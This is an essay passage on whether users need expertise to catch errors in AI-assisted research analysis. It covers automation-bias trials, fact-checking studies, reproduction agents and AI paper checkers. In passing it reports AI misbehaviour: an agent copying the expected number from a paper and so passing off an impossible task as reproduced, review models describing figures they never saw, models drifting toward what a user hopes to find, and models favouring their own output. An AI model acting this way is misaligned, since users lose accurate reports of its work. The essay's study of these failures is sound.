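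A user who knew research methods and statistics would have found clues in the charity's file. Besides the spike at 99, the programme group's scores are more spread out than the other group's, and chance would almost never produce so large a difference in spread between two samples of 400. But nobody could work out from statistics alone what 99 means. Once someone had explained the code, a statistician would also ask whether the people who skipped the question were less happy than the rest. If they were, deleting the 99s would still leave the programme looking better than it was.

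A user who knows how the data were collected can tell whether 99 is a real value or a code for a skipped question. The person who set up the survey form, for example, may know what the software writes when a question is skipped, even if they know no statistics and might misread the p-value.

If the manager knew how AI tools fail, they would know that the tools often use a file as it is. The manager might then ask how the tool had handled skipped questions, and if it replied that it had treated every number as a score, that could be enough to expose the error. Knowing only that AI makes mistakes is much less useful. The marketing staff in Virk and Liu's study had a warning about this on every task and still missed many flaws.

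The last kind is knowledge of one's own limits. It can prompt a user to seek help from someone who can find the faults, though it doesn't reveal them itself. To be useful, it would have to be specific. A user who realizes they don't know how a file records skipped questions can check the codebook, whereas "I'm no statistician" is too general to show where to look.

So the third premise is true of the manager, but the manager lacks only a little knowledge, which a colleague could probably supply. Realising that there is a question to ask is harder. Most of the World Bank applicants overlooked the explanation of 99 even though they had it in front of them.

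### Whether checking is easier than doing

People can often check work that they couldn't have done. A manager who can't write code can ask for a script that counts the participants over 65, then try it on a made-up list of five people, two of whom are over 65. If the script doesn't return 2, it is wrong. More generally, if a script gives wrong answers for a share q of possible inputs, the chance that k randomly chosen tests will expose the fault is

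1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each test has a 10% chance of exposing a fault, 20 tests will expose it 88% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, 20 tests will expose it only 2% of the time, so rare faults can remain undetected even after many tests.

A test like this checks the script but not the starting points. The script that averaged the charity's scores would pass, because the averaging was correct. To expose the problem, the manager would have to put a 99 in the test list and expect the script to ignore it, which only someone who already knew that 99 was a code and not a score would do.

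Other choices have no quick test. Suppose the participants average 60, people on the waiting list average 57, and residents of the area average 62. The programme appears to raise scores by 3 points if the tool compares participants with the waiting list, and to lower them by 2 if it compares them with residents. Both subtractions are correct. The waiting list seems the better comparison because those people also wanted to join, though they were probably better off to begin with if the charity admits the most distressed applicants first. A user needs nearly as much knowledge to judge the tool's choice of comparison group as to make that choice.

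Rejecting an analysis takes less work than doing one, because the analyst has to get every important choice right, while a reader needs only one good objection. The reader loses this advantage when accepting an analysis. To accept it with good reason, they have to be satisfied that none of the important choices was wrong, including any that the report leaves out.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

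Mathematical proofs should be well suited to checking, because each step either follows from the earlier ones or doesn't. In *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave eight research problems in statistical theory to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Four of the problems illustrate success and four illustrate failure.

In three of the four successes, the models' first attempts fell short, and they needed a brief hint that only someone who knew the field could have written. For one problem, a description of the standard approach was enough. For another, the model had derived an upper limit on a prediction error that was too loose to be useful, like an estimate that a programme changes wellbeing by between −50 and 50 points. A hint naming two relevant papers led it to a much tighter limit.

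The remaining success came from genetics. The researchers wanted the variance of an estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genes. They treated the effect of each genetic variant as a fixed but unknown number. Most papers on the method treat these effects as random draws from a distribution, and the AI model did too, even when the prompt specified fixed effects. Its derivation looked reasonable but was for the wrong problem. The researchers got the right formula only after telling the model explicitly not to assume random effects.

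A simpler case shows why the distinction matters. The charity estimates its programme's effect separately in 20 neighbourhoods and finds an average gain of 2 points. Each neighbourhood's estimate has a standard error of 4, and the true gains differ between neighbourhoods with a standard deviation of 3. If the charity wants to know about these 20 neighbourhoods only, it can treat their true gains as fixed, and the standard error of the average is

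√(4² ÷ 20) ≈ 0.89

If it wants to know about neighbourhoods of this kind in general, the 20 are a random sample, and the standard error is

√((4² + 3²) ÷ 20) ≈ 1.12

The p-value is about 0.025 in the first calculation and about 0.07 in the second, so the same gain is significant for one question and not for the other. Checking the arithmetic can't show whether the formula fits the question. To judge that, the user has to know which question the charity is asking and which formula answers it.

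Sun and colleagues conclude that AI shifts the need for expertise to framing the problem and verifying the result, without reducing it. They think AI may even raise the standard of expertise required, because users have to judge each draft quickly. This is a believable account of how these experts worked, but it is weaker evidence about anyone else, because they chose the problems to show both outcomes and no novices took part. Their warning that less experienced researchers might accept the random-effects derivation is therefore a prediction. Newer models have also replaced all three that they used, and a better one might follow the fixed-effects instruction the first time, though someone would still have to know the instruction was needed unless the model prompted them for it.

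### When it is rational to rely on others

People can't check most of what they believe, and philosophers have long debated whether that is a problem. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that relying on other people's knowledge is both unavoidable and rational. Someone with no evidence for a claim can still have good reason to believe it, if they have good reason to believe that another person has the evidence. Hardwig's example is research on how mass media affect voters. He could understand the studies but couldn't assess their merits, because he didn't know the research methods. If he insisted on judging everything for himself, his beliefs would be cruder and less reliable.

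Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a published report on a particle physics experiment that had nearly a hundred authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

If Hardwig is right, relying on an AI tool isn't irrational just because the user can't check it. But he adds that the chain of trust has to end with someone who has the evidence. The charity's chain doesn't, because the trustees rely on the manager, the manager relies on the tool, and the tool had no access to the codebook.

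The manager could have worked this out without statistics by remembering which files they had uploaded. For any starting point, a user can ask what information the tool would have needed to support it, and whether the tool had access to that information. This is harder to answer when the tool finds its own sources online. The check can reveal unsupported reasoning, but it can't show that the reasoning is sound, because the tool may have misread a source it had access to.

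### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Hardwig thinks a layperson's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds and incompetents. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is somewhat more hopeful, and asks how a novice can decide which of two disagreeing experts to trust. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that the novice could try to settle the disputed question directly, but this is unlikely to work because the experts are so much better trained. Goldman therefore looks for evidence about the experts. Of the five kinds he lists, track records and outside appraisals apply best to AI tools.

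A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other has no reply. Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He gives much less weight to quick, smooth replies, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. Fluency is an even weaker sign of expertise in language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong. Comparing two tools may still help. If one objects that 99 in the data could be a code for a missing value and the other has no answer, the user at least knows what to look up.

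**Agreement.** A second expert who agrees with the first adds evidence only if that expert was more likely to agree when the claim was true than when it was false. Let H be the claim that the programme works, and let X and Y be the events that two analysts each say so. The strength of their combined evidence is

[P(X | H) ÷ P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) ÷ P(Y | X and not H)]

where P(X | H) is the probability that the first analyst says the programme works if it really does. With invented figures, let that probability be 80%, and let it be 20% if the programme doesn't work. The first bracket is then 4, and a manager who started at 50% should now be 80% confident. An equally good and fully independent second analyst contributes another factor of 4, which raises the figure to 94%. But a second tool that also reads 99 as a score may be just as likely to agree whether or not the programme works.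 Its bracket is then 1, and the manager should stay at 80%. Goldman compares this to a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Tools from different companies are probably somewhere in between, and an outsider has no easy way to tell how independent they are.

For people, **appraisals by other experts** include degrees and professional qualifications. The nearest equivalents for AI tools are benchmarks and independent evaluations, which an unskilled user can look up. But these describe performance on particular tests, and a model's performance can vary a lot between tests that seem similar. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was much better at rejecting nonsense questions than at noticing flaws in requests for recommendations.

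**Interests and biases.** Goldman cites a study of cancer-drug research in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The developer of an AI tool wants to sell it but has no stake in whether the charity's programme works. The user's hopes may be a bigger problem, because when a conversation reveals what the user wants to find, the tool's answers can drift towards that finding over a long session. Goldman also worries about a bias that a whole field shares, which outsiders can hardly detect. AI models could share a bias in the same way, since Sun and colleagues found much the same strengths and weaknesses in all three models.

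Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can judge some past answers because those answers become easy to check later. In 2001, few people could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Users can judge an AI tool in the same way by seeing whether its code runs or its forecasts come true. The charity could also give the tool old surveys that its former analyst had handled correctly and compare the results.

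An AI tool's track record is of little use for checking its claims about causes. A charity will never see how its participants would have fared without its programme, so it may never discover that an estimate of the programme's effect was wrong. Developers also replace their models often, and a track record with one model may not apply to the next.

### What researchers recommend and what practitioners do

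Researchers who write about using AI put the most emphasis on knowing the subject and overseeing the output. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (Ribeiro, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 articles from 2022 to 2025 and sorts the competences they mention into eight groups.

| Competence | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Subject expertise and oversight of output | 123 |
| Deciding when and how to use AI | 55 |
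| Ethics, privacy and academic integrity | 53 |
| Writing prompts | 38 |
| Recording and reporting AI use | 29 |
| Designing studies that use AI | 20 |
| Understanding how AI systems work | 16 |
| Analysing and interpreting data with AI | 7 |

These figures count what the articles present as important, and they don't show that people with a given competence catch more errors. The top group also combines subject knowledge with habits such as checking sources and taking responsibility for conclusions, so it is unclear how much of the 123 belongs to subject knowledge. None of the eight groups is specifically about how the data were made, which is the only kind of knowledge that would have settled what the charity's 99 meant.

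The counts are rough even as a measure of emphasis. Ribeiro and colleagues found 147 mentions in the 40 articles, and an AI-assisted analysis found 199 in just 17 of them. They added the two sets together without removing duplicates, and they advise reading the totals only as a sign of relative prominence.

In practice, people's checks are often simpler. When Spivak and colleagues asked 18 data-visualisation practitioners about their checks in autumn 2025, eight mentioned looking for visible errors. Five spot-checked some of the data, and five checked summary figures such as the minimum and maximum. Four ran the code, three compared the output with the raw data, and three asked the same model or another one to check. Only two read the code. Some couldn't code at all, and tools often show a chart without the code behind it.

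The charity's analysis would pass most of these checks. The maximum score of 99 is within the scale, the code runs, and a comparison with the raw data would confirm that the file contains those 99s. Two practitioners said they asked for several types of chart for the same task, which might have revealed the spike at 99. These counts come from what people mentioned in interviews of about half an hour, so some probably do more than they said, and others less.

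A list of known error types may help people check an AI tool's answers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues drew up a list of 20 and tried it with ten more scientists. The scientists noticed wrong or incomplete answers without prompting, but the list seemed to help them find errors they had overlooked, especially wrong citations and subtle fabrications. The study had no comparison group. The scientists were also judging answers about their own papers, so the list might help users less if they wouldn't recognise an error even when looking at it.

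### What European rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to support "AI literacy" among their staff. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) softened this duty in July 2026. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the law now makes clear that no specific level of literacy is required. KI-Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) adds that employers don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level of competence.

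*AI Act Documents*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, reproduces the Act's definition of AI literacy, which covers the skills and knowledge needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. That is close to knowing how AI tools fail, but the definition doesn't mention knowledge of the subject, of statistics or of the data. A charity could meet the Act's literacy duty with a good course on chatbot errors, and its manager still might not think to look for the codebook.

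The Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Those people must be able to interpret the output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine produces without enough scrutiny. The July amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Analysing a charity's wellbeing survey isn't on the list of high-risk uses, so these duties wouldn't apply to it.

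Some research tools fall outside the Act. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces the current provisions on scope. One of the research exemptions covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, which could include an agent that a university built only for its own studies. A general-purpose chatbot wouldn't qualify because it has many other uses. An employer whose staff use one to analyse surveys therefore has the literacy duty but no duty to appoint a competent overseer.

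The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) give researchers non-binding advice. HU Berlin's *The European Commission has updated its Living Guidelines* reports that the new version puts more emphasis on researchers' responsibility for AI output and tells them to verify cited sources, factual claims and the content of summaries. Someone without specialist training can usually confirm that a cited paper exists and contains the claim, but judging whether the paper's data support the claim requires the knowledge of research methods that Hardwig lacked when he read the media studies.

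## How far expertise and training protect

The argument's third premise assumes that someone with the right competence would notice the fault. If competent people miss most faults too, training the charity's manager or hiring another analyst will help less than the premise implies. Three experiments have tested this, with doctors trained in using AI, specialists checking claims in their own fields, and researchers who could read statistical code.

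### Doctors trained to question AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got the recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

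The group with sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a loss of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The share of cases in which the physician's leading diagnosis was right fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. These averages cover all six cases, though only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the share of correct leading diagnoses in the flawed cases was

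90.5 − 2 × (90.5 − 76.1) ≈ 62%

Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so those who read the flawed advice probably did worse than the group as a whole. The errors were meant to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor, according to the ClinicalTrials.Veeva registry entry, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*.

The training may still have helped, since every participant had it and an untrained group might have lost more. Diagnosis is also only roughly similar to reading research. The facts of each case were correct and the errors were in the advice, so the physicians could check the advice against the facts. The charity's manager has a correct calculation based on a misread file, and that error is probably harder to catch.

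Ignoring ChatGPT would have protected the physicians from the planted errors but deprived them of much useful advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, an earlier trial that 58 physicians completed, those with access to a model scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so they presumably overlooked or rejected some good advice. According to an essay covered in Medical Economics, people often overrule algorithms they know to be more accurate, and highly trained experts do so most. Expertise may therefore lead a user to reject more correct output as well as more errors.

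### What experience adds

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that compared radiologists with different levels of skill. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They thought a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

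| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists made about a third fewer mistakes on the misleading cases than the least experienced, but they still got more than half of those cases wrong.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a stronger effect among 20 trainee radiologists who judged written cases. More advanced training was associated with lower odds of automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). At that ratio, if half of the junior trainees' answers had shown the bias, about 8% of the senior trainees' answers would have. Because there were so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller.

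### Specialists checking their own field

For *DeepFact*, PhD students checked claims in AI-written research reports on questions they had posed themselves, in fields from control theory to public health. Each had published at least one paper as first author in the area. From six reports, they chose the three they felt most confident checking.

Checking a single hard claim can take hours, so nobody had a full answer key. A quarter of all items were therefore test claims with known answers, which the researchers hid among the real ones. They made false claims by altering genuine sentences from reports, for example by swapping cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For true claims, they chose narrow ones with citations, and a model and then a person confirmed that the source supported each claim. The students knew that they had to pass hidden tests to receive full pay, but not which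 claims were tests.

The researchers aimed for one true claim to every four false ones, and the final set had 120 false claims out of 143. Working alone, the students judged 87 claims (60.8%) correctly. Someone who rejected every claim unread, including the true ones, would have scored 84%. A more useful figure is the share of false claims the students caught, which was between 53% and 73%. It was 53% (64 of 120) if they judged all 23 true claims correctly, and 73% if they got every true claim wrong.

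An ordinary report contains fewer false claims. Among the test claims that the researchers had not altered, 27% turned out to be unsupported. A student who accepted every true claim and caught 53% of the false ones would be right about

0.73 + 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 87%

of such claims. So the 60.8% probably understates how often specialists are right about a typical report, but a specialist who is right 87% of the time can still miss nearly half of the errors.

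In three further rounds, the students saw an AI agent's verdict on each disputed claim, with its reasons, and decided whether to change their own. They knew that both their answers and the agent's contained mistakes. The agents improved from round to round, and the students' accuracy rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%.

| Student's first answer | Agent's answer | Claims | Student right afterwards |
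|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The students judged disagreements with the agent well, accepting its correction in 32 of 40 cases and being misled in only 4 of 23. But when a student and the agent had made the same mistake, nothing prompted the student to look again, and all 16 of these mistakes remained. No group rechecked its answers without an agent, so some of the later improvement could have come from students getting to know the reports better.

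In the pilot work, specialists in one branch of language-model research were often slower and less accurate on reports about a neighbouring branch. Senior academics had broader knowledge but often paid less attention to fine detail, so the researchers recruited PhD students.

### Researchers looking for coding errors

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams in Assessing Research*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) tested people who knew the methods. At seven events in 2024, they randomly assigned 288 researchers, from master's students to professors, to 103 teams. Each team received a published social science study with its data and code, and had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for errors and propose further checks.

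Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT however they liked, and "AI-led" teams had to have ChatGPT do the work. Members of these AI-led teams passed it the files and ran the code it gave them, but agreed not to read the article, code or data themselves.

| Average result | Without AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Minutes to reproduction | 82 | 93 | 180 |
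| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the finding, such as a wrongly constructed variable. The AI-led teams were much like unskilled users, except that they had the necessary skills and had agreed not to use them. Because participants were randomly assigned to teams, the gap between 1.70 and 0.23 is good evidence that using those skills makes a difference, at least with 2024 models.

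The gap between 1.70 and 0.74 is less certain. The number of errors found varied widely between teams, and the simple comparison gives a p-value of 0.049. Adjusting for factors such as the team's software and skills lowers it to 0.006. But the share of known errors that teams missed was only 4 percentage points higher with AI than without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On average, teams missed 85% of the known errors. The paper's estimates imply that the teams without AI missed roughly 78%. These researchers had the code and explicit instructions to look for errors, though they earned nothing extra for finding any. Nearly all of them reproduced the published numbers, which shows that reproducing results is a poor way to check their starting points.

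### What newer agents can do

The 37% figure no longer reflects what AI can reproduce. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two agents the data and code from 54 papers and had them work without human help. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, completed 93.4% of the 221 tasks correctly and got every task right for 78% of the papers. Codex, running GPT-5.3-Codex, completed 62.1% of the tasks correctly and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. Apart from ten deliberately impossible tasks, the test included only results that people had already reproduced exactly. In Xu and Yang (2026), *Scaling Reproducibility*, an AI-assisted workflow fully reproduced 237 of the 251 political science papers whose materials were accessible.

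In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026) gave their agent the harder task of writing its own code from the text of 20 cancer studies and the registry data behind them. It reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. Of the 420 it failed to reproduce, the researchers attributed 251 to missing or revised data and 48 to the agent's own mistakes.

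An unskilled user can therefore now get past many of the technical obstacles that stopped the AI-led teams, but noticing that something is wrong takes a different skill. The ten impossible tasks lacked necessary data or code. Claude Code recognised this every time when it had only the replication files, but in just 63.3% of attempts when it also had the published paper, because it tended to copy the expected number from the paper. A user who couldn't follow the code might mistake that number for a successful reproduction.

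*Can AI do replications?*, an informal test, looked directly at known coding errors. GPT-5.2 didn't notice that a regression left out necessary terms, although GPT had caught the same error in earlier attempts. Newer models may be more reliable, but the higher reproduction rates don't establish that.

Users also need expertise to judge an AI tool's warnings. Liu and colleagues' system also looked for reasonable alternative choices that would seriously change a study's conclusions, and flagged 55 of 579 findings. Experts reviewed ten of these. In nine, the system hadn't shown that a reasonable alternative changed the conclusion, and the tenth needed further review. A user who trusted the flags would have doubted at least nine findings without good reason.

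### Ability and attention

People can miss a fault because they wouldn't recognise it, or because they never examine the place where it is. If a is the probability that a reader examines the faulty point, and r is the probability that they recognise the fault once they do, the chance of catching it is

d = a × r

Expertise mainly raises a user's chance of recognising a fault when they examine it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert would recognise 90% of faults but examines only 30% of the places where they occur. The expert catches 27% of the faults, not much more than the 20% caught by a novice who examines everything but recognises only one fault in five.

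Brodeur and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that attention matters. Random assignment made the teams about equally able, and the AI-assisted teams could read everything, so if they really found fewer major errors, the cause was how they worked. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that some participants may have left part of the responsibility to the AI. But over-reliance alone does not explain the result. The AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT more tended to find more errors, although that difference could be due to chance.

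The *DeepFact* students could mostly recognise a fault once someone pointed it out, since they resolved most disputes correctly. When they later saw how the researchers had made the hidden claims, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers. They struggled to find the evidence unaided, and attention had faded over long sessions in the pilot study. However, the extra mistakes in neighbouring fields suggest limited ability.

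Ability also seems to explain much of the difference between the radiologists, who all worked under the same conditions. The physicians' results could reflect a lack of either ability or attention. The planted errors were meant to be recognisable, but the low scores without AI in the earlier trial suggest that many physicians would have struggled to reach the right diagnosis alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, warning signals raised scores by 7.6 points. This is consistent with a lack of attention, but the signals also gave physicians information about which advice was wrong.

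Low ability to check AI output and low attention to it can reinforce each other. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. Someone who doesn't know how to check a result has little reason to try, so they may also pay less attention to it.

### Whether competence is necessary or sufficient

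Competence is clearly not enough to protect users. It is harder to say whether it is necessary, because none of the three main experiments included a group without it. The answer also depends on the fault, since looking up a code takes far less knowledge than judging a comparison group. Sometimes the tool can supply knowledge the user lacks, as it did for the consultants who found errors in a statistical plan with ChatGPT's help. So users don't always need to be competent in advance, but a person or a tool has to recognise the fault.

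The third premise is therefore too simple. Unskilled users do lack competence that would help them, but skilled users often fail to apply theirs, so both groups are at risk. How much an expert can help also depends on what the expert sees. A statistician who read only the charity's finished report would have little evidence to judge it by.

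## Whether AI checkers and set procedures can replace the user's competence

The argument's fourth premise is that when the tool and its user have both missed a fault, nothing else reliably catches it. An AI checker, a model that looks for errors in work by people or other models, might catch it. So might a set procedure, such as writing down the analysis plan before anyone sees the data. If either did so reliably for someone who couldn't judge its output, the charity's manager could do without the analyst's knowledge, and the argument would fail even if its other premises were true.

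### Errors planted in clinical trials

In a 2008 study, 607 peer reviewers assessed three clinical trial papers without knowing that researchers had planted methodological errors in them, such as a faulty procedure for assigning patients at random. The reviewers found 27% of the errors. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California extended this test to 15 language models in the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the 2008 papers, according to the Polish technology site Geekweek, and even the weakest model found more than half.

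The human figure is probably too low. Nobody had told the 2008 reviewers to list every error, so many may have stopped once they had a good reason to reject the paper. A reviewer who found one fatal flaw among four planted ones and stopped would score 25%. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair because a model doesn't stop looking. The models can also draw on reporting standards that weren't in wide use in 2008. But a checker that finds 96% of the faults is a serious objection to the fourth premise, however well people did.

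The models might have memorised the old papers in training, so Rust's team also planted errors in 58 trials published in 2026 and gave the models no internet access. The best result on these trials was 99%. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), a news item on the Russian science site N + 1, reports that the second set contained the same 14 types of error as the first. Two Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, scored the reviews without knowing who had written them. Another Claude model came top, but the judges had a fixed answer key, which leaves much less room for favouritism than asking which review is better.

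It matters more for an unskilled user that clinical trials follow strict and fairly uniform designs, which makes departures easier to spot than in, say, a charity's survey. It also matters that the models raised objections in 14% to 29% of cases where nobody had planted anything. Some of those objections were probably fair, because the models' most common complaint about unaltered papers was that the conclusions went beyond the results, and authors often do overreach in this way. But a user who can't assess an objection can't tell whether it is fair or a false alarm.

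### Tests with lower scores

AI checkers did much worse in other tests, partly because the models were older. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, from 2025, used 91 real errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. No model found more than about 21% of them. It isn't clear how much of the improvement since then comes from better models and how much from planted errors being easier to find than ones that authors and reviewers had missed.

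Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Most were plain contradictions, such as an abstract that reported a speed-up of 2.5 times when the results showed 2.25. Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review. Adding one sentence with instructions to check the abstract's numbers against the tables and the claims against the figures raised this to 22.2%. Neither model found any of the reversed trends under the ordinary prompt. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures that the model had never received.

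Both models in Alharbi's audit were already well behind the best ones when it was published in August 2026, so 12% is a poor guide to what a current checker can do. The study is more useful as a warning about the phrase "checked by AI", because a manager who doesn't follow the field is unlikely to know whether a product's model finds 96% of planted errors or 12%. The reviews in the audit would not have revealed how weak the models were, since both models gave 7 or more out of 10 even to papers that human reviewers clearly rejected.

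*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four AI models with experts on 24 papers that bear on whether a virus similar to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts and all four models answered detailed questions about each paper. The researchers then tested whether adding each model's answers to the experts' lowered agreement within the group. It didn't for GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano, so by this measure each behaved like one more expert. Two Gemini models were more lenient and too often accepted that a paper had met a criterion for showing that a microbe causes cancer.

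The models' most persistent weaknesses were in judging methods and finding contradictions, the skills that matter most here, although the study couldn't compare their error rate on those tasks with the experts'. The questionnaire also helped the models by directing them to specific checks, such as whether the sample size was appropriate and whether the paper contradicted itself. A user with no training could borrow someone else's competence by giving a model the same questions, but someone competent has to write them for each kind of study first. An earlier test, *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (2025), took a similar approach with the standard checklist for reporting trials. The models recognised items that a paper reported well but couldn't reliably detect what was missing or flawed.

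Sometimes researchers measure only whether a review looks good. Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’* describes how Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard University compared 134 paid human reviews with reviews by a Claude Opus model. GPT-5.5, used as a judge, preferred the AI review every time. Three former journal editors, who judged ten pairs, preferred it 87% of the time. There was no answer key, so a review could win by being thorough and well organised even if some of its objections were wrong. In *The Machine Starts*, the political scientist Musgrave thinks their paper overclaims. Musgrave reached that view by reading the paper, then had Claude Opus 5.5 review it, which confirmed the criticisms and added to them.

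Models may also be poor judges of their own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. Self-checking can still help, since a second check of the cited papers exposed most of the systems' wrong claims about whether research was new. But the manager would do better to ask a different company's model to check the analysis. That avoids a model's bias toward its own work, but not a mistake that both models make, such as reading 99 as a score.

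### What an unskilled user can do with 26 flags

Suppose, with invented figures, that a checker examines 100 analyses, of which 20 are flawed. It catches 90% of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

flawed and flagged = 20 × 0.9 = 18

sound but flagged = 80 × 0.1 = 8

The checker raises 26 flags, of which 8 (31%) are false, and misses 2 flawed analyses. If only 5 of the 100 analyses were flawed, the same checker would raise 14 flags, and about two thirds of them would be false. Flags are therefore less reliable when faults are rarer. At the rates reported for Rust's team (96% of faults caught and 14% to 29% false alarms), between 37% and 55% of the flags would be false if 20 analyses were flawed, as in the first case.

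The user could throw out every flagged analysis, which takes no competence. Of the 74 analyses that remain, 2 are flawed, which is 2.7% compared with 20% before. This also discards 8 sound analyses, but that is worthwhile for someone screening a large pile of papers for a reading list. The method is therefore a counterexample to the fourth premise.

The charity is in a different position because it has one analysis and wants to know whether its programme works. If the checker flags it, the chance that it is flawed is 18 ÷ 26, or 69%. The manager can't use the result with confidence and has no replacement. The natural next step is to ask the tool to fix the problem and run the checker again. If the tool produces a new version that is just as flawed, and the checker has an independent 10% chance of missing the flaw each time, the chance that at least one of five versions passes is

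1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

In practice, the checker's misses won't be fully independent, so the true figure is probably lower. But a user who keeps revising until the flags stop, without understanding them, is partly selecting for flaws the checker can't detect.

Whether the manager can settle a flag depends on how the checker words it. If the flag says "Check whether 99 is a code for a missing answer", the manager can look in the codebook, but the manager doesn't have the expertise to judge a flag such as "The comparison group is probably unsuitable". Even a flag that names a source can take expert reading to resolve. According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the chemist Sebastian Pios noticed that an AI model's predicted boiling points kept differing from those in a standard reference database. Pios assumed at first that the model was wrong and only found the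 database's errors by going back to the original literature.

Skilled users can benefit a lot from the errors that AI checkers flag. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez had AI check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five, and all five turned out to be real. One was in a proof from Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, in a section whose author had long had doubts about it.

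In a less encouraging example, from astrophysics, someone used Claude Opus 5.5 to check 659 papers in detail and reported 872 "major errors" in a post that spread widely in November 2026. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) is a computer scientist's reply. Durrett took some of the flags to a specialist, the astrophysicist Paul Torrey, which is a sensible step for a user who lacks the expertise. The first flag on the list concerned a claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence, and that the checker's "correction" relied on a measurement method the field generally avoids. Torrey looked at only a few flags, from papers he already knew, so his review doesn't show how many of the 872 are false. But a user with no specialist to ask would have had to accept or reject the whole list.

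Specialists also judged most disputes with an AI agent correctly in the *DeepFact* study. So a good checker helps competent users more than incompetent ones, except when users can discard flagged work without much loss.

### What a checker can't see

Every planted error in these tests left a trace in the paper. Rust's team altered the text, so a paper with a faulty way of assigning patients described that faulty method. Alharbi made sure the manuscript still contained the evidence against each false statement. If a real trial had assigned its patients badly but the paper described a proper procedure, a checker reading the paper would find no sign of the error.

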